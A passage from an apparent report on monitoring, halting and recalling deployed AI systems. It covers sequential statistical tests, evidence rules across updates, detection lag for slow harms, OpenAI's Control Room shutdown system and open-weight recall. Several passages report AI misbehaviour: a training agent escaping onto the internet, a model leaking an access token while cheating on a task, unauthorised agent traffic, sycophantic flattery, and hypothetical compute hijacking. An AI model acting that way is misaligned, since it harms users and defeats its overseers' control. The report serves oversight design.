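Setting the line at 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, even if the board checks after every conversation for years. The ratio works like a gambler's balance that starts at $1. If the true rate is 1 per 1,000, every conversation is a fair bet, because it multiplies the balance by an average of 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998 ÷ 0.999) = 1. The average balance therefore stays at $1, however long the game lasts. A gambler who stops on reaching $20 can get there at most one time in 20, since a higher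 chance would push the average above $1. The actual chance of a false alarm here is about 4%, because an incident usually takes the ratio past 20, not exactly to it.

The continuous test requires somewhat stronger evidence at any given moment than a single look would. After 10,000 conversations, the board would need 19 incidents to halt at the 5% level, compared with 16 if it looked only once, at that point. But continuous testing lets it act much earlier if the problem is severe. If the true rate is 2 per 1,000, the ratio reaches 20 after about 8,400 conversations on average.

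By the same argument, if the true rate is 2 per 1,000, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.05. A board could therefore use a ratio that low as evidence that the rate has not doubled.

The 5% limit depends on several assumptions:

- The board chooses both rates and the halt line before seeing the data.
- Each audited conversation has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Ten conversations with the same distressed user would break this assumption, so the board should sample at random and avoid counting one user many times.
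- Reviewers classify conversations correctly. If they wrongly flagged just one safe conversation in 1,000, a safe product would look almost exactly like the feared one.
- The expected rate is right. If the ordinary rate were really 1.2 per 1,000, the chance of an eventual halt would be about 19%, although the system had not become any worse.

### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a method for cases where the ordinary rate is uncertain and nobody knows what form a change will take. It raises an alarm only if errors, or another measure of harm chosen in advance, increase by more than a set tolerance. Many earlier methods raised an alarm whenever the incoming data looked different. For a chatbot, that would produce many useless alarms, because users can start asking about a new film without making the answers any more dangerous.

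Their method first calculates a cautious upper limit on the original error rate from a labelled sample of old data. As new results come in, it calculates a cautious lower limit on the current error rate, using a formula that stays valid however often the results are checked. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance, the method raises an alarm. The chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays below a level the user chooses, such as 5%.

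In one experiment, researchers trained a program to recognise handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only shifting the digits' position consistently did enough damage to raise an alarm, although a person would arguably find this the mildest distortion. In another experiment, adding fog to photographs reliably raised an alarm only at the most severe of three levels. Both results would have been hard to predict from how the images looked, which is a good reason to measure harm directly after an update.

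The method requires independent results and a measure with a maximum value, such as a score of right or wrong. It also needs correct labels for at least some of the new data, though these can arrive late. When conditions drift, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a system that had performed well for a year could do badly for some time before the average rose enough to cause an alarm.

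One remedy is to start a new test every week while keeping the old ones running, and to raise an alarm when any of them does. This no longer limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period to 5%, but if each test has a 5% chance of ever giving one, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) develops another way to detect such changes and shows that the expected delay in detection is shorter when the harm is greater.

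Medical AI is rarely monitored this carefully. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after release. The review covered gaps in reporting, so some of the other tools may have had plans that it did not count. But Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) found that most AI systems deployed in radiology lacked robust monitoring. Radiology accounts for about 76% of FDA-authorised AI devices.

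Dolin and colleagues argue that occasional manual checks by clinicians find problems too late, and that averages can hide harm to one group of patients. They propose testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen, and then which patients the change affects. For performance, they suggest comparing the tool with both its earlier results and a fixed minimum. A tool that started well above the minimum could get much worse and still meet it, while one that started near the minimum could fall below it after a small decline.

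As an alternative, they consider letting a model keep learning from new data so that it adapts to change by itself. They object that constant updates create a "moving target", which makes it hard to reproduce a fault or find its cause. The model could also learn from random noise and become less accurate without anyone noticing.

The biggest practical obstacle is the shortage of correct labels, because finding out whether a diagnosis was right can take months or an expensive review. Dolin and colleagues suggest having experts label only the most informative cases, or using earlier outcomes as substitutes. Their proposals cover predictive tools but not language models, which can give different answers to the same question. A board overseeing a chatbot could therefore borrow the statistical approach but would need its own way of grading answers.

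### What to do with the evidence after an update

After each update, a board could start its evidence over from zero, carry all of it over, or carry it over only if the charter classes the change as minor. A company could exploit any of these policies, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much.

If the board restarts the ratio at 1 after every update, a company can avoid a halt by updating often. Suppose the true rate is 2 per 1,000, reviewers audit 1,000 conversations a week, and the company releases an update every week that leaves the rate unchanged. The board has only about a 2% chance of halting the rollout in any one week, and about a 16% chance over ten weeks. Without the restarts, its chance over the same 10,000 conversations would be about 72%. Frequent restarts can also hurt a company with a safe product, because every version brings a new chance of a false alarm.

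Carrying over all the evidence lets a company use a safe version's record to offset incidents from a dangerous one. After 50,000 conversations at the expected incident rate, the ratio would be about one in five million. If an update then doubled the rate, the board would need about 48,000 more conversations on average to reach the halt line, compared with about 8,400 from a fresh start. In the earlier example of 16 incidents in 10,000 conversations, the combined ratio is only about 3, but the updated version's own ratio is about 35, which is enough for a halt. Carried-over evidence can also count against a repaired version. If a faulty version had reached a ratio of 15, a single incident after the fix would halt the rollout.

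Carrying evidence over only for minor changes resembles the FDA's approach, but it gives the company a reason to call every change minor. The company could also split a large change into small ones. Fourteen updates that each raised the incident rate by 5% would almost double it. No practical audit would catch one such update, because by the formula in the previous section, detecting a rise from 1 to 1.05 incidents per 1,000 conversations takes about 6.4 million conversations per version. Even an honest company can misjudge what is minor. OpenAI traced the flattery in its April 2025 GPT-4o update to several changes that had each looked beneficial.

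| Policy | How a company could exploit it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after every update | Update so often that evidence never builds up | Keep a second test running across all versions |
| Carry everything over | Build up credit with a safe version, then release a riskier one | Also test each new version from a fresh start |
| Carry over only for minor changes | Label large changes minor, or split them up | Let the board classify changes, and compare each version with the original |

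The third policy is the best starting point, provided the board writes the list of minor changes and treats everything else as major. A correction to the menu text could be on the list, but new weights should not be, because retraining can alter any behaviour. The company would have to log every change, including changes to instructions and filters, and record which version handled each conversation.

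The board could then run one test on the current version, so that credit from earlier versions doesn't hide a new fault, and another on the whole rollout, to catch a persistent problem that frequent restarts would otherwise hide. Each additional test needs a share of the false-alarm allowance. Two tests that each have a halt line of 40 have the same combined limit of 5% as one test with a line of 20, and each restart adds to the total chance of a false alarm.

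The board could also remove much of the incentive to update constantly by refusing to expand the rollout until the current version's ratio had fallen to 0.05. A version with no incidents would need about 3,000 audited conversations, and one with the expected rate would need about 9,700 on average. A company that released a major update every week would therefore delay its own rollout. At 1,000 audits a week, however, even a safe version would typically wait almost ten weeks, so the board would need more reviewers to stay close to the charter's schedule.

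The rule should not delay urgent repairs. A company could immediately send a fix to everyone who already has the system, and wait for the new evidence only before giving it to more people.

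## How long diffuse harms take to show

The last review in the illustrative charter comes six weeks after launch. If a chatbot gradually makes people worse at their jobs, or leads employers to hire fewer beginners, the board will probably see no sign of it by then, and the company will release the new version to all 200 million users. The problem is detection lag, the time from first exposure to a harm until someone with the power to act learns of it.

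### Where the time goes

A diffuse harm shows only after it has developed, someone has recorded it, and someone has worked out that AI caused it. The board then needs time to decide. That time isn't strictly part of the lag, but it makes sense to count it because people keep signing up until the board acts.

| Source of delay | Can better monitoring shorten it? |
|---|---|
| The harm develops | No, although an early sign may appear before the harm itself |
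| The harm enters the data | Yes, with automatic reporting or monthly statistics |
| Someone attributes it to AI | Partly, with a control group and good records of who used AI |
| The board decides | Yes, with a written stopping criterion and emergency meetings |

Tracing a harm to its cause can take much longer than the other steps. Facebook opened in 2004, and Braghieri and colleagues published their estimate of its effect on students' mental health in 2022. Tracing the cause can also be slow inside a company that has all the data. OpenAI's engineers noticed their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand it until July.

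### Doctors who get used to AI

The main evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who were used to this help performed without it.

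Four Polish clinics introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, in which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

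The clinics' caseload changed as well as their use of AI. Because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and almost doubled their examinations. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no figures on how long doctors spent looking for growths, which could strongly affect how many they found. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

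A Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
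|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Most of the less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. So there was no clear sign of lasting learning or loss. However, some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase, which makes that group's result less certain.

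Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Given the Norwegian figures, a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely among experienced doctors, but a smaller one is still possible. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study.

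The Polish study shows how much of a lag can be avoidable. The drop appeared within about three months. Budzyń and colleagues collected the records between April and October 2022, and the journal published their results in August 2025, 44 months after the first clinic began using the software. By the usual formula, a board would need about 820 examinations before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large. The four clinics did nearly that many in six months. A board that received their figures every month could have had a warning by spring 2022, although it would still have had to account for the suspended screening programme.

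A board would also have needed data from examinations without AI to measure how well doctors worked without it. The trial's days without AI provided that data, and an employer could collect similar data by asking programmers to complete an occasional task without their coding assistant. Even then, the adenoma rate is a surrogate endpoint for the harm that matters, missed cancers, which may take years to appear.

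### Jobs for young workers

Researchers have much more data on employment, but they still disagree about how AI has affected it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in more exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for changes at individual firms.

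Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, uses a simpler measure without that control. By this measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The 19% reflects changes since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. By June 2026, young people's employment had fallen about 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen about 10% in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and UK.

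Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the technology sector and interest rates as explanations. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that control for firms' overall hiring, as the 2025 figure did, have also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

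The American data do not show which firms used AI, but the Danish data in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) do. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where AI should matter most, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. They found no effect on average earnings or hours two years after the launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

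Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had declined in Denmark's AI-exposed occupations, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is a strong argument against blaming AI for the decline. However, the data end in December 2024, and AI has become far more capable since. The comparison would also miss any effect shared by both groups, for example if employers without chatbots also stopped hiring beginners because they expected to need fewer of them.

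Newer data have not settled the matter. In September 2026 the US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* reported that employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. That month Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The findings could both be right, because the most exposed graduates are only a subset of graduates, and a graduate who settles for a worse job is not unemployed.

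Fairlie and Wu describe the debate as having "no consensus on the magnitude of impacts nor even the timing". They list four recent papers that found sizeable effects and four that found limited effects or other explanations. By then, ChatGPT had been available for almost four years.

Suppose two monitoring boards had set their stopping criteria in advance. One would halt deployment if young people's employment in exposed occupations fell 10% behind, and the other if chatbot users' earnings fell by 2%. In summer 2025, the first board would have had to halt based on the American figures, while the second could have continued based on the Danish ones, even though both had good data and followed their rules correctly.

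An early review would have been even less useful. If the American gap grew steadily to 15% by July 2025, it was under 1% six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, too small for even the Danish study to detect. Seasonal changes in employment could easily have hidden it too. Fairlie and Wu found that young graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so a board comparing April with June would have seen a large rise regardless of AI's effect. No interim review during ChatGPT's rollout could have relied on the employment evidence.

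### What happens during an 11-month lag

Fast growth makes every month of delay more costly than the last. Suppose that a service starts with 100,000 users and doubles every month, and that it has a harmful effect nobody has noticed. The lengths of the delays are invented:

| Source of delay | Time taken | Users by the end |
|---|---|---|
| The harm develops | 6 months | 6.4 million |
| The harm enters the data | 2 months | 25.6 million |
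| Someone attributes it to AI | 2 months | 102.4 million |
| The board decides | 1 month | 204.8 million |

After 11 months, the service has 100,000 × 2¹¹ users, or about 205 million. Half of them joined in the final month, while the board was deliberating. If the data arrived within days, attribution took one month, and a written rule let the board act at once, the process would take about seven months. The service would then have 12.8 million users, one sixteenth as many.

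Growth also makes a slow harm look rare. Suppose that the harm affects one user in 1,000, always six months after they join, and that nobody leaves. At month 11, only the 3.2 million people who joined by month five have used the service for long enough. The board would see about 3,200 cases among 205 million users, or one in 64,000. If the remaining users develop the harm at the same rate, another 201,600 cases will follow. The board could avoid this mistake by comparing people who have used the service for the same length of time.

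### Holding each stage for the length of the lag

The company could instead keep each stage at a fixed size for as long as the harm would take to detect. The table compares several versions of this rule, assuming that demand would otherwise double monthly and level off at 204.8 million. A user-year is one person's use of the service for a year.

| Rule | Time to reach 204.8 million users | Users after 11 months | Use lost to the delay |
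|---|---|---|---|
| No holds | 11 months | 204.8 million | None |
| One 11-month hold at 100,000, then monthly doubling | 22 months | 100,000 | 188 million user-years |
| An 11-month hold at 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million | 44 months | 100,000 | 478 million user-years |
| An 11-month hold before every doubling | 121 months | 100,000 | 1.7 billion user-years |

Even a single hold denies users substantial benefits, including when the service is harmless. If one service in ten caused serious harm slowly, a single hold would be worthwhile only if the average harm per person exposed exceeded about eight times the benefit of a year's use. The harm could be that large if a service made many users psychologically dependent, but probably not if it made them slightly worse at spelling.

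The first stage may also be too small. If an event normally happens to 10 people in 100,000 over the 11 months, a board comparing 100,000 users with an equal control group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate reached about 27 per 100,000. With a million people in each group, it could detect a rise to about 14 per 100,000. A single hold at a million users would prevent almost the same amount of use as one at 100,000, because both numbers are tiny compared with 205 million. The larger stage would expose ten times as many people, but the board would learn much more from it.

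A hold this small would not reveal an effect on employment. A service with a million users is unlikely to change how a country hires graduates, and the effect might appear only once most employers had adopted AI. Competitors would also keep growing during the hold, unless the same rule applied to them.

An 11-month hold would outlast many models. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. A hold would therefore have to apply to a kind of use, such as companionship for teenagers, and continue when the model changes. The board would also have to guess how long a harm would take to appear before it had seen the harm. Holding a stage makes most sense when there is a specific reason to expect a serious delayed effect on individuals, while other uses expand sooner.

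### Finding slow harms sooner

Early indicators can shorten the wait for data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main results there every month. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from reduced hiring. People who have never had a job generally can't claim, so the tracker could miss many of the young people most affected. Faster figures also do not show whether AI caused the change.

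Panels, which follow the same people over time, help more with attribution because researchers can compare each person with their own past. They have to start before the release, since researchers can't measure users' earlier loneliness or skill afterward. The main difficulty is keeping people in the study. If a panel lost people as fast as the survey of Character.AI users did, a board that wanted 10,000 people after a year would have to recruit about 27,000. Humlum and Vestergaard avoided much of this problem by using official records, which cover people whether or not they answer a second survey. Such records exist for pay and hours, but not for emotional dependence.

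Access for outside researchers could speed up attribution too. Stein and Dunlop point out that cloud companies, app makers, users and the people affected each hold different information about how AI is used, and that AI companies have declined to commit to sharing theirs with public bodies. They want regulators to require access for outside assessors and vetted researchers. For employment, the most useful records might be the dates when each firm bought AI tools. Researchers could link these dates to payroll data to see whether firms hired fewer young people afterwards. Purchase records would still miss workers who use AI on their own. In Denmark, about 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work.

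The board could also continue its reviews after full release, for example at six months, one year and two years. The company would have to keep a holdout group and the relevant logs until then, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy. Stein and Dunlop note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a standard corrective action follows, so the charter should specify the action that would follow each late finding. If users' unaided skill declined, the action might be a new randomised test or a warning to employers. If graduate hiring fell and economists could not yet explain why, it might be an order to give researchers the missing records.

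## What a halt can and cannot undo

When a clinical trial stops, patients stop taking the drug, though any injuries may last. Stopping an AI release is less clear-cut because the same model may be running in a chatbot, in other companies' products and on the computers of people who downloaded it. Strictly, a halt only stops the release from reaching more people. A rollback returns existing users to the earlier version, and a recall takes the system away from them. The effect of each depends mainly on who controls the machines running the model.

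| Where the model is | Who can stop it | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted chatbot | The developer | Minutes to a day | Answers people have acted on, and their attachment to the model |
| Other companies' products | The developer, the cloud company or the product's maker | Equally fast, but customers need time to switch | Broken products, or products that use another model |
| The developer's own systems | The developer | Within 35 seconds of a decision, in OpenAI's research systems | Code the model changed and information it sent out |
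| Open weights | Each person with a copy, or the cloud company they rent from | No general recall is possible | Every private copy, including altered ones |
| Models trained on its answers | The owners of those models | Whenever they choose | Whatever those models learned |

A regulator with legal recall powers can order anyone under its authority to act, but it cannot retrieve model copies it doesn't know about.

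### Hosted chatbots

The developer of a hosted chatbot can replace the model for everyone at once. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that disrupted some of the company's services for 55 minutes in July 2025, until engineers restored the earlier code. A fault like this is easy to spot because requests fail, whereas OpenAI took days to recognise that its April 2025 GPT-4o update flattered users.

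Even a quick rollback can't undo the answers users have already received. Someone who stopped taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the company has since withdrawn that version. The developer could search its logs for such conversations and warn the users, much as a carmaker writes to the owners of a faulty car. The illustrative charter doesn't require this, and adding the requirement would be useful.

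### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested strongly, though this was a product replacement, not a safety halt. Some had become attached to the model and its eagerness to please, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

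The final withdrawal was more gradual. OpenAI first gave its newer models more personality and let users adjust the models' warmth. On January 29, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people missed it, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. Even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, because ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

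OpenAI acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some users. It published no measurements of how the withdrawal affected users' health, and protest and frustration don't prove that anyone was harmed. But a monitoring board should take that possibility seriously. If it recalled a chatbot because people had become too dependent on it, the most dependent users would probably find the loss hardest. They might need notice, a gradual change of model or help from a person, all of which are hard to arrange in an emergency stop.

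The episode also shows how dependence can make a company less willing to halt a model. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) had predicted that withdrawing a model would become harder as more people used it for more important things. They noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people relied on either. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year. A company with evidence of serious harm would have a stronger reason to keep a model withdrawn than OpenAI did in August 2025, but it would face the same complaints.

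### Products built on the model

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that GPT-4o and the other models removed from ChatGPT remained available through its API, the service that lets other companies' software use them. A company with a companion app could therefore have kept offering GPT-4o to its customers. This makes sense when a developer retires an old product, but in a safety recall it would leave the fault in place in products other than ChatGPT. A charter would have to list every route by which people reach the model.

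Cutting off all those routes at once has its own dangers. The day after the retirement, Patel (2026) asked on a Microsoft help page, in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, whether the end of a related model, GPT-4o mini, also applied to Microsoft's cloud. Patel needed to switch models before a live product stopped working. This retirement was scheduled in advance, but an emergency recall might give a hospital or a crisis line no time to switch, and its staff might not know that their software depended on the model.

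Developers can ease the change for some customers. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations selected older models for a limited period while they adapt. In a recall, that option would be safe only if the older models did not share the fault.

### Control Room and the 35 seconds

Developers have the most direct control over models running in their own research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the models used in training, evaluation, data processing and other research, and can stop them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

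1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model under training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The process can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests it governs until the system is working again. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. ChatGPT and other public services run on a separate system with its own shutdown procedures, so the 35-second figure does not measure how fast OpenAI could withdraw a product.

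The figure also leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. When an agent in training got out onto the internet on September 20, 2026, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, TechSpot reported. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. If Control Room had been in place and someone had decided to stop the run on seeing the alert, it could have ended within about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of those 19 minutes would have passed before the 35 seconds began.

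Some effects outlast any halt. TechSpot also reported that an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access token, a kind of password, while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. Stopping the model would not have made the token secret again, so someone would still have had to cancel it. If a halted model has written code for its developer, engineers may have to check every change it made. After the September escape, OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run, which at least avoided building on a model that had already misbehaved.

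Limiting who uses a model makes this kind of repair easier, as OpenAI noted after its July 2026 pause. With a few users and good logs, a company can look through most of what a model did.

### Responses short of shutdown

*Deployment corrections* is an early proposal for dealing with dangers that appear after a model's release. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a developer who could choose only between full service and shutdown would hesitate too long, so they described five kinds of response. Developers have since used something like each of them, though not necessarily because of the paper.

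| Response | What the developer can do | Later example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some people, or serve only an approved list | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | Staged rollouts cap the number of users |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the model's memory or limit its autonomy | Anthropic added a filter before restoring Fable 5 |
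| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut off tools such as web browsing | OpenAI suspended research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet |
| Shut down | Remove the model from sale, switch it off or destroy it | Anthropic took Fable 5 offline after a government order |

A developer can combine these responses, for instance by cutting off the public while still serving emergency services. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of requests each customer may send per hour, which unexpectedly makes the model useful for running autonomous agents. Some users then direct the agents against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers, and the model stays on the market.

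In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing an even narrower response, a system that could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a more careful model. He said the switch applies to one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users got no notice and could find out only by asking. A board could use this method to stop GPT-4o from answering people in distress while leaving it available for creative writing. But users should know when the switch happens, especially if they chose the model themselves.

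Most of the work has to happen before an incident. A follow-up paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), stresses that these responses depend on thresholds and continuous monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues also want a written plan that names who can act, including when senior staff are unavailable. In another invented case, a model hijacks other users' requests at night to get more computing power. Once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off all but essential customers. At about 5 a.m., the head of the security team shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep.

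The plan would also cover customers, who would need a fallback such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. Contracts would have to let the developer restrict the model, because a guarantee of minimum service with no exception for emergencies could push the developer to restore a dangerous system too soon. O'Brien and colleagues add that for some uses, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, it may be safer to limit AI's involvement in the first place than to rely on a fallback.

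The proposal leaves open who should have the authority to act, but gives examples of sharing it. Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord. During the Covid-19 vaccine trials, either the company or the safety board could prompt a pause if it was concerned about a participant's illness. Restarting was slower, and AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. Developers have adopted much less of this part of the proposal. In every example in the table, the developer or a government made the decision, with no independent board involved.

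### Why nobody can recall open weights

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. If Amazon later found a serious fault, it could delete its own copy of the weights, ask other websites to do the same and publish a corrected version. It could not make anyone who already had Ergo delete it or install the correction, and people who wanted to exploit the fault would have little reason to do either.

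For open models, Partnership on AI suggests that developers monitor public forums for problems, tell their partners about significant incidents and consider ending support. These steps help careful users. A licence that forbids harmful uses may also give the developer grounds to sue, but it can't shut down copies of the model.

A partial remedy exists for very large models, because most people who want to run one will have to rent machines. The Next Web reported that Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in late October, has a trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help to detect harmful uses of open models, identify who is responsible and shut those uses down. That could disrupt a large fraud operation, but it would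 not stop a government or a company with its own data centre, or anyone running a smaller model on their own computer.

A published model can also weaken other companies' control over their own models. In a third invented case, people use a leaked model to devise attacks that get past the filters on a stronger model hosted by another company. That company considers limiting access to approved customers, but fears that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

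The important decisions therefore must come before publication. The developer should first compare the model with models people can already download. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests. If equally capable models are already free to download, withholding Ergo would prevent little harm. Coding scores are only a rough guide to how much harm withholding it would prevent, and the developer would need to make the same comparison for hacking and biology.

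The developer should also modify the model as an attacker would and test the result. Partnership on AI recommends checking before release whether further training could undo the safeguards. If retraining can make a model answer dangerous requests, it should be treated as a model that answers them. Finally, the developer could offer the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights, since a hosted model can still be rolled back.

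### Models trained on another model's answers

Withdrawing a hosted model also cannot undo distillation, in which a company sends the model many questions and trains its own weaker model to produce similar answers. The withdrawal stops further copying, but the company's model keeps what it has already learned.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competitors. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

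A company that trains a new model on another model's answers usually copies the original incompletely. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon also keeps them out of the answers the company collects. But a fault that runs through ordinary answers, such as flattery, could pass to the new model, and recalling the original would not affect the copy. The original developer can best intervene while the copying is under way, by limiting requests or blocking suspicious accounts. Before a model becomes widely available, a monitoring board could ask for evidence that these defences work.

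### Asking for more evidence before harder-to-reverse steps

The harder a step is to reverse, the more evidence a company should need before taking it. A company can reasonably accept some doubt and learn from a small rollout if it can undo a mistake within a week, but it has to resolve much more of the doubt beforehand if the mistake would be permanent.

A release that a halt cannot undo needs stronger evidence of safety, as an invented example shows. A board thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it causes incidents at twice the expected rate. Releasing it immediately brings 1 unit of benefit if it is safe and does 10 units of harm a week if it is dangerous. If the company hosts the model and would roll it back after a week, the harm could be 10 units, so the board should proceed once the odds of danger fall below 1 to 10. If the company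 publishes the weights and people use them for 100 weeks, the harm could be 1,000 units, so the odds would have to fall below 1 to 1,000.

The board can estimate how long this would take by using the likelihood ratio from the earlier test, with an expected rate of 1 incident per 1,000 conversations and a feared rate of 2. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so the ratio must fall to 0.4 for the hosted model and to 0.004 for the published one. If the model is safe, this takes about 3,000 audited conversations on average for the hosted model and 18,000 for the published one. At 1,000 audits a week, the board would wait about three weeks for the hosted model and 18 for the published one. The possible loss from publishing is 100 times as large, but the board needs only about six times as much evidence. These audits would cover only the hosted version, so the board would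 need separate tests of what people could do with altered weights.

OpenAI already applies part of this principle to training through its guidelines on safety documentation. O'Brien and colleagues extend it to publication. For models that would advance hacking and other offensive abilities without much better safeguards, they rank training as least risky, release as riskier and publishing the weights as riskiest.

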